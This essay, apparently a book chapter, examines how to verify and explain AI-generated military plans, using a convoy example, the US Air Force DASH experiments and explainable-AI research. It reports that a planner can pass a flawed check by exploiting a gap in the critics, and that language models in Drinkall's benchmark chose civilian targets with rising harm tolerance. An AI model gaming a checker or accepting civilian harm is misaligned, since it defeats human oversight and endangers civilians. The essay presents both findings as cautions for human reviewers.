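Computer scientists have a strict way to test feasibility, which they call plan validation. Someone first describes the situation as a list of facts and quantities, the state: the trucks are at the depot, each has fuel for 400 km, and the clock reads zero. Each action then gets preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects, which change the state. A program such as VAL, which planning researchers wrote to judge entries in their competitions, goes through the plan in order. It checks the preconditions of each action and, if they hold, applies the effects. A plan with actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and starting state $s_0$ is valid if, for every $i$ from 1 to $n$,

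$$a_i\text{'s preconditions hold in } s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = \text{the result of applying } a_i \text{ to } s_{i-1},$$

and the goal holds in the final state $s_n$. The program does no searching, so one pass is enough, however long the planner took and however odd the plan is. Despite the name, this is verification, because it takes the stated requirements as given.

| Action | Fuel before, in km of driving | Fuel needed | Result |
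|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the garrison by the northern road | 400 | 210 | Passes; arrival after 14 hours |
| Unload | 190 | 0 | Passes |
| Drive back | 190 | 210 | Fails, 20 km short |

The convoy meets the time limit, since 210 km at 15 km/h takes 14 of the 36 hours. But the round trip is 420 km and the trucks' range is 400 km, so the plan is not viable as drafted, and the staff has to add fuel trucks. The direct road, at 240 km there and back, is well within that range.

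The shortage may be larger than it first appears. Twenty kilometres for each of sixty trucks comes to 1,200 truck-kilometres, or three full tanks, which spare cans might cover. But the 400 km range presumably assumes normal driving. If driving slowly at night in low gear raises consumption by 10%, the trip takes as much fuel as 462 km of normal driving, and the shortage triples to just over nine tanks. VAL would not detect this because it uses whatever range someone entered, but a mechanic might.

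Adding fuel trucks also changes the plan. They have to make the same long trip, the reduced escort has to protect them, and refuelling takes time. The planner's 88% estimate was for a convoy without them, so the planner has to produce a new one.

A missing precondition could matter more than the fuel. A night march needs darkness, and this one takes 14 hours, which is longer than most nights. If the night lasts ten hours, the convoy will have covered 150 km by dawn, with 60 km still to go. It could hide through 14 hours of daylight and finish the next night, arriving 28 hours after it left. It would still be on time if it left within eight hours. But if nobody has listed darkness as a precondition, the program will pass the original plan even in midsummer. Likewise, the plan fails the fuel check only because someone wrote down that the trucks must return. Drivers and engineers may therefore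 help more by reading the list of preconditions than by reading the plan.

### Letting a language model propose and other programs reject

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes a planning system built around such checkers. A language model generates a candidate plan, and separate programs or people, called critics, test it. If a critic finds a fault, the model can use that feedback to try again. The model may also translate the plan into the strict format a critic needs, or help people fill in requirements they left vague. Because the critics do the vetting, a plan that passes can carry a formal guarantee, at least where someone can write a formal critic.

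The fuel critic would report that the convoy will run out of fuel 20 km before the end of the return leg. The model might then add fuel trucks, and all the critics would have to run again, because fixing one problem can cause another.

Persistence makes up for a lot of bad guesses. If each guess independently has a chance $r$ of passing, the chance that at least one of $k$ guesses passes is

$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

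A model that produces a passing plan on only one try in ten has a 90% chance of producing at least one within 22 tries. But repeated tries also make it more likely that a flawed plan will pass because of a gap in the critics' checks. For example, a model told that its trucks will run out of fuel on the way home can add fuel, but if no rule requires the trucks to return, it can also pass by leaving them at the garrison.

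A sound critic passes only plans that meet the stated requirements, however good or bad the planner is. The case for separate critics therefore never depended on the claim in the paper's title, which is harder to defend now that language models prove open conjectures.

The more serious limits concern the critics. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) questions whether a person can usefully prompt the model towards a better answer without being able to tell if the answer is right. A staff with an unfamiliar plan is in that position. The paper also points out that nobody can write a sound checker for tasks that rest on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state as rules. In such tasks, it is easy to mistake another language model for a competent critic because nothing exposes its mistakes. A simulator can sometimes replace the checker, but then the simulator's own errors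 matter.

### How often AI plans pass: the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has released some of the few public figures on how often AI plans are viable. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, bring software teams to Las Vegas for about two weeks to write planning tools and test them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The figures come mainly from press releases and interviews with officials who run the experiments, so outsiders cannot examine the data behind them.

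The first round took place in April 2025. The official release, Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes tools that suggested actions for a given unit or object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four company teams and one Air Force team wrote the tools. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools, then another with them. With the tools, average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with comparable errors. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the two scenarios were similar but not identical. Because the battle managers always used the tools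 second, practice or an easier second scenario may explain part of the gain.

DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best weapon system for a target. According to figures Major General Robert Claude gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That is a 120-fold speed-up in total time and a 400-fold speed-up per option, but the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, put it at sixteen-fold.

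Some of the AI's options would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude described one kind of mistake, choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Such a plan looks fine to anyone who does not know the weapon. A checker could catch the mistake with a single precondition, that infrared weapons need clear weather, but only if someone had thought to include it.

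Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that after only two weeks of development, the software was as accurate as humans, who also make mistakes. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. More than two-thirds of the invalid recommendations therefore had the same cause, which suggests that a few well-chosen preconditions can remove most bad plans.

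AI tools can generate more options than people can check by hand. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or over 100 a minute. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, or 90 for every problem. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* explains that the tools ranked their suggestions. Users could therefore look only at the top few, but a tool that fails to account for clouds when it picks a weapon will probably do the same when it ranks the weapons. Even ten options would take an officer 20 minutes to check at two minutes each, which is longer than the human staff took to write three options it already understood.

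DefenseScoop, whose reporter watched part of the event, also reported an example of a useful unfamiliar option. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He saw the merit of that idea as soon as it came up. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment, so he might well miss an error in a plan that relied on it.

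The best-known result comes from DASH-3 in September 2025, where US, Canadian and British personnel and seven software teams worked on whole courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' options. The tools took less than a minute, while the humans took around 19 minutes. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up).

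Most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* came from Ohlund himself. The organisers chose tasks outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel, and gave them an hour under heavy pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. The people and the AI tools both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the people often forgot or misremembered details.

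The 97% figure, however, comes from one tool, whose developers had cleaned up all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. A headquarters with untidy records should expect a lower figure. According to Ohlund, none of the six company tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison is still useful because wars do present tired people with problems they weren't trained for, and software that retains every page of the briefing has a real advantage then. But the experiment cannot show how the tool would compare with an experienced staff on a familiar task.

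Weather is a particular concern after DASH-2. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes the laboratory's commander, who called weather a key focus of DASH-3 but perhaps hard to code for. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools have stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

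There is also the question of what the percentage covers. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many options the evaluators judged or what made one viable. One participant described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good basis for further work. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If every step had a 97% success rate, with independent errors that nobody caught, only

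$$0.97^{13} \approx 67\%$$

of plans would come through without a mistake.

Unfamiliar plans may also fail more often than average. If one plan in ten is unfamiliar and all the failures are among those, an overall failure rate of 3% means that 30% of the unfamiliar plans fail. To find out, the Air Force would have to ask experienced staff to mark the plans they would never have thought of, and report the pass rate for those separately.

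Later rounds have been more ambitious but have produced less evidence on quality. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for the three earlier tasks into one workflow. Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the operators also served as expert evaluators, looking for limits in the software's decision logic while developers sat behind them. One captain said his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking without the tool, and could complete five or six with it. The data analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and the early trends he described were about speed.

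*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, a U.S. Air Force release by Henley, dates the next round to July 2026 and says it again included rapid generation of courses of action. Henley reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running, and that Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards problems with no perfect answer. The release gives no viability figure, but one would be less informative for such problems because several viable plans may each give up something different.

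### Intent, rules of engagement and proportionality

Programs can check fuel because everyone agrees on what a kilometre is. Other requirements on a military plan are harder to write down.

A commander's intent is a short statement of what the operation is for and how things should stand at the end. It lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan breaks down, and much of its value comes from what it leaves open. The staff can turn parts of it into limits, such as requiring that at least 50 trucks arrive. Suppose 50 arrive, but the enemy destroys the half of the escort that is at the bridge. Whether that fulfils the intent depends on what the commander needs the escort for next week. The staff will have to ask the commander, who may not have considered the question before.

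Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom troops may use force. Many of them are well suited to a checker, such as a ban on firing in a certain area or a requirement that a general approve the use of a certain weapon. A rule that allows troops to fire on anyone showing hostile intent is not, because someone on the spot has to judge what that person is about to do. The rules can also change after a plan has passed, as they did in the July experiment, so the checker must then run again with the new rules.

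Proportionality is the hardest of these to check. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage are both forecasts, and they have no common unit. Armed forces can set a ceiling on expected civilian casualties, and a program can enforce it. But a strike below the ceiling is still unlawful if it is expected to kill two civilians for almost no military gain. So a person, advised by a lawyer, has to weigh the estimates, though a program can collect them.

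The convoy plan raises such questions at the bridge. Feints are lawful ruses, so deceiving the enemy there is not a problem in itself, but it may become one if the enemy responds with shellfire that hits nearby houses. The planner's score may well not account for those houses.

Drinkall's benchmark gives a staff some reason for caution about having a language model do the legal review. He ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choosing the actions over many turns. He counted strikes on civilian and dual-use targets (the bridge would be dual-use, since civilians and the military both need it) and gave strikes a simulated casualty value to measure each model's tolerance for civilian harm.

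All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a staff that approves the opening of a long operation should not assume that the AI's later proposals will be as restrained.

Drinkall tested general models, all now superseded, and does not claim that his results predict how specialised military systems behave. Strikes on civilian targets would also be easier to prevent in his simulation than in a war, because the models chose from a fixed catalogue of actions and a simple filter could have removed every such strike. In a real operation, the hard part is often establishing whether a building is civilian. The benchmark is more useful as a method that a headquarters could apply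 to its own model, with its own rules of engagement, before relying on that model.

### Why Lean can certify a proof but not a war plan

The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that checking can work well when people can state exactly what they want. In Lean, a small core program does all the checking. People have to trust that program and read the theorem's statement and definitions to confirm that they match what was intended. They don't have to follow the proof itself, which can be very long and take a route no mathematician would have thought of. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture passed Lean's check, so the result stands even if few people understand the proof.

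An unfamiliar war plan would be much easier to accept if something similar were possible. But the truth of a statement such as "The convoy will reach the garrison" depends on the enemy, the weather, the road surface, the drivers and things that nobody on the staff has considered, so no one can write a complete list of what a proof would have to cover.

Proofs with conditions are still possible and useful. For example, the convoy will arrive after 14 hours if the northern road is open for its whole length, the trucks can keep up 15 km/h, and nothing stops them. Nobody needs to check that reasoning again, so the staff can put all its effort into checking the conditions. An engineer can find out whether the road will bear loaded trucks, and a mechanic can say how much fuel they burn at that speed. However, the staff cannot look up how the enemy will react to the feint.

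## Asking for reasons: the kinds of explanation a planning system can give

The planner's model must contain some assumption about how the enemy will react to the feint, or it could not have produced an 88% chance of success. A good explanation would state that assumption so that an intelligence officer could dispute it.

People want different things when they ask a machine for reasons. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing (Gunning, 2017), lists six questions that users have, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When do you fail?" No single method answers all six. Any method can also produce a reason that did not lead to the plan, and detecting this requires separate tests.

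### Marking the inputs that mattered most

The simplest explanation is a ranking of the inputs by how much they affected the output, often shown as colours on a map. One way to compute it is to remove one input $j$ from the full set $x$, run the system again and record how far its score $f$ falls:

$$I_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } j).$$

A widely used tool called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the system on each and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the importance scores.

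For the convoy, such a tool might give its highest scores to the position of the enemy reserves, the hour of sunset and a report that the northern road is empty. Staff worried about planted data would then know which report to trace first. But the ranking doesn't show how the planner used each input. The reserves could score high because the planner predicts that they will stay at the bridge, or because it predicts that they will move too slowly to matter.

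The ranking can also miss an input on which the plan depends. Suppose a drone and an informer both report an empty road, and the planner's estimate stays at 88% if either report is removed but falls to 60% if both are. Because the ranking is based on removing one input at a time, both reports score zero. If the enemy staged the empty road to deceive both sources, staff who rely on the ranking will check other inputs instead of these reports.

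*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the broader criticism that tools such as LIME do not clearly distinguish correlation from cause. They can even highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the predicted outcome. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) argue that experts need a superhuman strategy explained in the terms of their own field, which research had not yet made possible for strategic problems. An officer thinks about surprise and reserves, and would have to translate a list of weights into those terms.

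### Forcing the plan the staff expected

A "why" question is ambiguous until someone names the alternative. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* with the story that the bank robber Willie Sutton, when asked why he robbed banks, said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks and not other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. A contrastive explanation answers a question that names the alternative, such as "why this plan and not the one I expected?"

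Most questions about plans seem to contrast a particular decision with an alternative. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why" and about 90% made such a contrast. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action. However, the participants already understood the planning model. When engineers introduced automated planning to drilling, users first asked how the model worked in general and asked about particular choices only after they trusted it. A military staff with a new planner may also have these general questions.

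The method answers a contrastive question by planning again. Software turns the question into a constraint (here, that the trucks must use the direct road) and adds it to the planner's model. The same planner solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original. The user can then add or drop constraints until satisfied with an explanation or with one of the alternative plans.

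Forcing the direct road lowers the convoy's chance of success from 88% to 70%. This comparison is fairer than scoring a plan the staff has drafted itself, because the planner looks for the best plan that uses the direct road. (The staff should repeat it once the planner has added fuel trucks.)

An 18-point gap doesn't explain much by itself, because the two plans differ in route, speed and use of the escort. A second question can separate the effects of these differences. The figure in the last row is invented for this purpose.

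| Question | What the staff forces | Chance of success in the planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 88% |
| Why the northern road and not the direct one? | Direct road | 70% |
| Why a feint, when the whole escort could stay with the trucks? | Northern road, no feint | 64% |

Without the feint, the northern road is worse than the direct one. Its 18-point advantage depends entirely on one assumption in the planner's model, that the enemy's reserves will stay at the bridge for as long as the feint lasts. If the staff deletes that assumption and runs the planner again, the direct road comes out ahead.

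Forcing alternatives can also expose a weak search. Let $S(\pi)$ be the score of a plan $\pi$, $\Pi$ the set of all plans the model allows, and $\Pi_\phi$ those that also meet the staff's constraint $\phi$. Since every plan in $\Pi_\phi$ is also in $\Pi$,

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\phi} S(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} S(\pi).$$

If a forced plan scores higher than the original, the planner missed it the first time. This can easily happen because planners with limited time often return a workable plan rather than the best one.

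The method has limits that matter to a headquarters. Staff can ask only about things the model represents, so if it leaves out civilians, nobody can ask why the plan avoids or endangers them. The answers also concern the model, not how the planner searched it. Finally, the method works best with a planning program that accepts new constraints. If a learned policy has rarely trained on the direct road, it will perform badly when forced to take it, and that route will look worse than it is.

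The staff can also ask what would have to be different for the planner to choose the direct road. The answers are called counterfactual explanations, and there are usually too many of them. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, point out that a large change to one condition may alter a decision, but so may small changes to several. They borrow a philosopher's example in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure seems worth mentioning. Software can't reliably tell which explanations are worth mentioning, so an officer may get a true but useless answer, such as that the planner would take the direct road if the enemy had no reserves.

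### Correcting the staff's picture

While contrastive explanation starts from the staff's question, model reconciliation starts from the differences between the planner's model of the situation and the staff's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, observe that older systems justified a plan entirely in terms of their own model, which helps little if the listener has a different one. They propose finding the smallest set of corrections to the listener's model that would make the plan the best available according to that model.

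One example is a warehouse-style robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck in its arm for no apparent reason and drive off. Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan, without describing the rest of the robot's model.

To compute such a correction, Chakraborti and colleagues write each model as a set of simple statements about the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of each action. Let $M_H$ be the human's model and $\hat{M}$ the same model after some corrections. Let $C(\pi, \hat{M})$ be the cost of the planner's plan $\pi$ in the corrected model, and $C^*_{\hat{M}}$ the lowest cost that any plan has there. The shortest complete explanation consists of the corrections that lead to

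$$\arg\min_{\hat{M}} \left|\hat{M} \,\Delta\, M_H\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}},$$

where $\Delta$ picks out the statements that are in one model but not in the other. A search program starts from the human's model, changes one statement at a time to match the planner's, and stops when no other plan is cheaper than $\pi$.

For the convoy, a plan's cost can be its chance of failure. The staff expects the reserves to leave the bridge once they learn of the trucks, so it rates the northern plan as poor. Replacing that expectation with "the reserves stay at the bridge while the feint lasts" makes the northern plan the best. This one-sentence explanation contains the same assumption that the forced comparisons uncovered.

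Each correction changes a belief to match the planner's model, as if that model were always right, so a staff should read the corrections as a list of disagreements. Suppose an engineer knows that a culvert on the northern road is too weak for loaded trucks, but it is recorded as sound in the planner's model. The list will then also include the "correction" that the culvert will hold, which the engineer can reject immediately.

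A minimal explanation can also be too short. Suppose the planner's data show that an enemy drone patrols the northern road, but also that it does not fly at night. The staff knows neither fact, and the two cancel out, so the shortest explanation omits both. An officer who later comes across the patrol in the data will think the plan is a blunder until someone finds that the drone does not fly at night. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer type of explanation that no remaining difference between the planner's data and the staff's knowledge can overturn, but it takes more time to compute and to read.

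There may also be several shortest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value explanations differently even when the explanations are equivalent in theory. "The reserves will stay at the bridge" and "the reserves lack the fuel to reach the northern road" might each be enough to show that the plan is best, but an intelligence officer would much rather have the second, because aerial photographs of fuel trucks could confirm or refute it.

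The greatest obstacle is that the software needs a written version of what the staff believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that this exists in the same formal language the planner uses, and that the human is as able as the planner to work out the best plan. But in a staff of a dozen officers, each pictures the enemy differently, and most have not written their picture down. Krarup's method needs only the officers' questions, so a headquarters can probably use it sooner.

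### Reasons in plain English

A language model will answer any question the staff asks, in military vocabulary and within seconds. It generates reasons the same way it generates all its text, one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. If the staff asks for reasons after the plan exists, the model is continuing text that includes the plan, so its answer will tend to fit the plan. However, the reasons it gives need not be the ones that shaped the plan.

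The answer may still be useful, because it contains claims that people can check. Suppose the model writes that the feint will hold the reserves at the bridge for 10 hours, which keeps the northern road clear. The march takes 14 hours, so the reserves would be free to move while the convoy still had 60 km to go. If the convoy has to hide through a day, half the escort would have to keep up the feint for more than a day. An officer can find this fault without knowing whether the 10-hour estimate played any part in producing the plan.

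A more demanding use of a written explanation is to turn it into a rule and run the rule. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) does this for learned policies, and the resulting transparent rules perform satisfactorily on certain tasks. For the convoy, the rule might be "use a feint and the longer road whenever the reserves are close to the bridge". The staff could give the planner twenty other convoy problems and count how often its choices match the rule. A rule that predicts the planner's choices deserves more attention than a fluent paragraph, though the planner could be making those choices for a different reason.

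*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of surprising AI behaviour, notes that models can now justify their actions in English and suggests that this may help people learn from superhuman systems more quickly. That seems plausible where the learner can test the lesson by playing another game. For a single military plan, a safer design would have a language model translate an officer's question into a constraint, a planning program calculate the result, and the language model describe it. The figures would then come from the planner, and the staff could check the description against them.

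### Planners built to be readable

These methods all explain an existing planner, but developers can also build a planner that people can read directly. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) compares the two approaches. Explaining an opaque system through a simpler model works with whatever technique currently performs best, but the explanation inherently differs from how the system operates. A readable system avoids that mismatch, but it is only an option if it performs well enough.

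Neural program policies are an attempt at a middle way for military plans. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) first defines a small language for the problem, which groups raw observations and commands into meaningful chunks. A neural network then learns by reinforcement within that language. It has far fewer options to choose from than if it gave every military unit a separate command each second, and the resulting plan is a trace people can interpret. A convoy trace might read "feint at bridge; move trucks north; break off feint when trucks arrive".

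Harradon and colleagues tested the approach on standard control problems and on a version of StarCraft II extended with sea forces, undersea forces and support functions. A surrogate model, which stands in for the simulation, ran about 10,000 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating the convoy's 36 hours would take about 13 seconds, so a staff could explore many variants.

A readable trace shows the staff what the units will do and in what order. It doesn't show why the network chose a feint over a larger escort, because that choice is still made in the network's weights. The planning language also limits which plans the planner can find. If the language's designers left out feints, the planner would never propose one, and the staff would never know that anything was missing. Readability comes partly from ruling out plans in advance, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find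 plans that nobody would have thought of.

### Teaching people a machine's idea

Teaching people the idea behind a plan, so that they can find such plans themselves, is more ambitious than explaining the plan. The best evidence that such teaching is possible comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero's network that seemed absent from human play and taught some of them to four grandmasters, all of whom have held world championship titles.

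AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a direction in that space. They took the line of play AlphaZero preferred and a line it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \text{ for every } t \le T.$$

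Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred and rejected lines, and $T$ is the number of moves followed. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, keeps the direction simple by setting most entries to zero. The researchers avoided methods that mark important inputs, partly because many such methods suit quantities that vary smoothly, while much of a chess position consists of yes-or-no facts.

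Most of the directions were useless for teaching. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each direction, then checked whether it improved on new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's games could, which would leave 17 or 18 of every thousand.

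The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no names or verbal explanations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

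Together the players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from players learning to expect odd answers. Still, these players had spent their lives looking for unusual moves, so a general hint to do so probably taught them little.

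The players learned without any explanation. Schut and colleagues used examples because verbal explanations can go wrong, but they admit that it is unclear what some examples of the same idea have in common. One idea involved giving up the queen for a long-term advantage, and a grandmaster called part of another plan "not natural". Even after the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed more than half the solutions.

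Later work suggests why these ideas are hard to put into words. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play.

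*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked from 2016 to 2019, just after AlphaGo's victory, and then settled at a higher level than before. Modern professionals now come close to the engine Leela Zero on this measure. The rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause, though earlier, weaker Go programs may have contributed. Humans still make more mistakes when more fights are under way at once, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Players appear to have learned to enter complex positions that they still handle less well than engines do.

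*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) finds that machine discoveries can last among people if they have the right level of difficulty, people can pass them on, and they bring a clear advantage. Chess and Go make these conditions easier to meet. Their rules are fixed, and both players see the whole board. Numerical ratings show who is stronger, and centuries of recorded games show what people already know. A learner can study any number of positions that depend on the same idea, with an answer for each, and can play again the next day.

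The convoy staff has only one plan and 36 hours, but a headquarters could use the method in peacetime. Its planner could produce forty convoy problems in which a feint works, and officers could practise on them so that fewer good plans would look strange in a crisis. But the answers would come from a simulator, so officers could learn tactics that exploit its flaws as easily as sound ones.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme and its successors

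DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, is still a main source of evidence on whether explanations help users. It funded three approaches: models designed to be readable, neural networks that learn more explainable features, and tools that infer a simpler model of an opaque system by experimenting on it.

Turek's DARPA presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* summarizes user studies with 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom worked without supervision. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. These findings suggest that explanations could help a staff with an unfamiliar plan, though the effort of interpreting them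 is a concern because that staff will also be short of sleep.

Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to play cleverly, heading towards an enemy and turning down a side path at the last moment. The team wanted to show that it turned because of the enemy, but their explanation software kept producing nonsense. They eventually suspected that the problem was the agent itself. When they removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule, so there was no reasoning for the software to uncover. Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so.

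Incoherent answers may therefore be evidence about the planner and not just the explanation tool. If small changes to the convoy problem make the planner jump between unrelated plans, the staff has learned something important about the planner before understanding any of the plans. More varied training helps. After training on 10,000 variants of a game called CoinRun, one type of agent coped with 90% of new variants and another type with 80%.

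The same team later tested explanations in StarCraft II. Players defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI that was good in some situations and bad in others. After seeing explanations, players understood the AI better and scored higher. The team found no significant improvement without explanations. An earlier version of the experiment had little success because the AI's behaviour was too complex to explain in an hour. A military plan is far more complex than ten marines in a game. The players were also learning when to use an agent they could watch repeatedly, which is easier than judging a surprising plan seen once.

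In later military work along these lines, the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Charles River Analytics, the company where Druce works, a $1.8 million contract for a tool called RELAX, or Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Explainability. Charles River Analytics' *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* describes an "explanation dictionary" of concepts that operators understand, and a causal model that links the agent's decisions to those concepts. The tool is meant to show which features were critical to a decision and what future states the agent predicts. For the convoy, the predicted states might be the most useful, because a map of where the planner predicts the reserves will be at each hour would show at once that they never leave the bridge.

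In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), Druce says that explanations gave users a more accurate picture of the agent, helped them use it in the right situations and increased their trust. He calls all three results statistically significant, but the article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects, so readers can't tell whether the effects were large enough to matter in practice. The team also knew what drove the agent's decisions in the test scenarios, so it could grade the users' accounts of them. Nobody would have that knowledge for an unfamiliar plan in a real war.

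### Whether better plans must be harder to explain

If Hill and Blair are right that the most creative plans are the hardest to understand, explanation will fail for the plans where a staff needs it most. DARPA's programme started from a similar view. Its best-known chart places deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, and places decision trees, which people can follow branch by branch, low on performance and high on explainability. Turek's presentation labels the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than plotting measurements.

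The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has replied that people often assume this trade-off without showing that it exists. Her examples are mostly predictions from tables of records, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where simple models can do about as well as opaque ones. These examples are a good reason to demand evidence for the chart, but they don't show whether simple models would do as well at planning a war, where the number of possible actions is enormous and the enemy reacts.

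*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the other side. It models explanation as a search through a network of knowledge for a route from what the listener knows to the new insight. In this model, an explainer who knows more may find explaining harder, even with perfect communication and no motive to deceive. The chess results fit this, since the strongest layers of a network were the least human-like and Schut and colleagues struggled to name what they had found.

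A plan that is hard to find can still have merits that are easy to explain. A planner may need millions of simulated battles to discover that a feint would work, but an officer can grasp the idea in one sentence. Eurisko's fleet took a long search to find, yet anyone who knew the rules could see why a ship that was almost impossible to hit was useful. Some good plans may have no such short explanation because their advantage is the sum of many small ones, but nobody has shown that these are the best plans, or even that they are common in war.

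Model reconciliation could be used to test whether better plans need longer explanations, because it measures an explanation's length by the number of corrections the staff would need before the plan looked best to them. Researchers could take several hundred plans from one planning system and compare that number with how much each plan improves on the staff's own. If Hill and Blair are right, plans that offer larger improvements should need more corrections. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for military plans.

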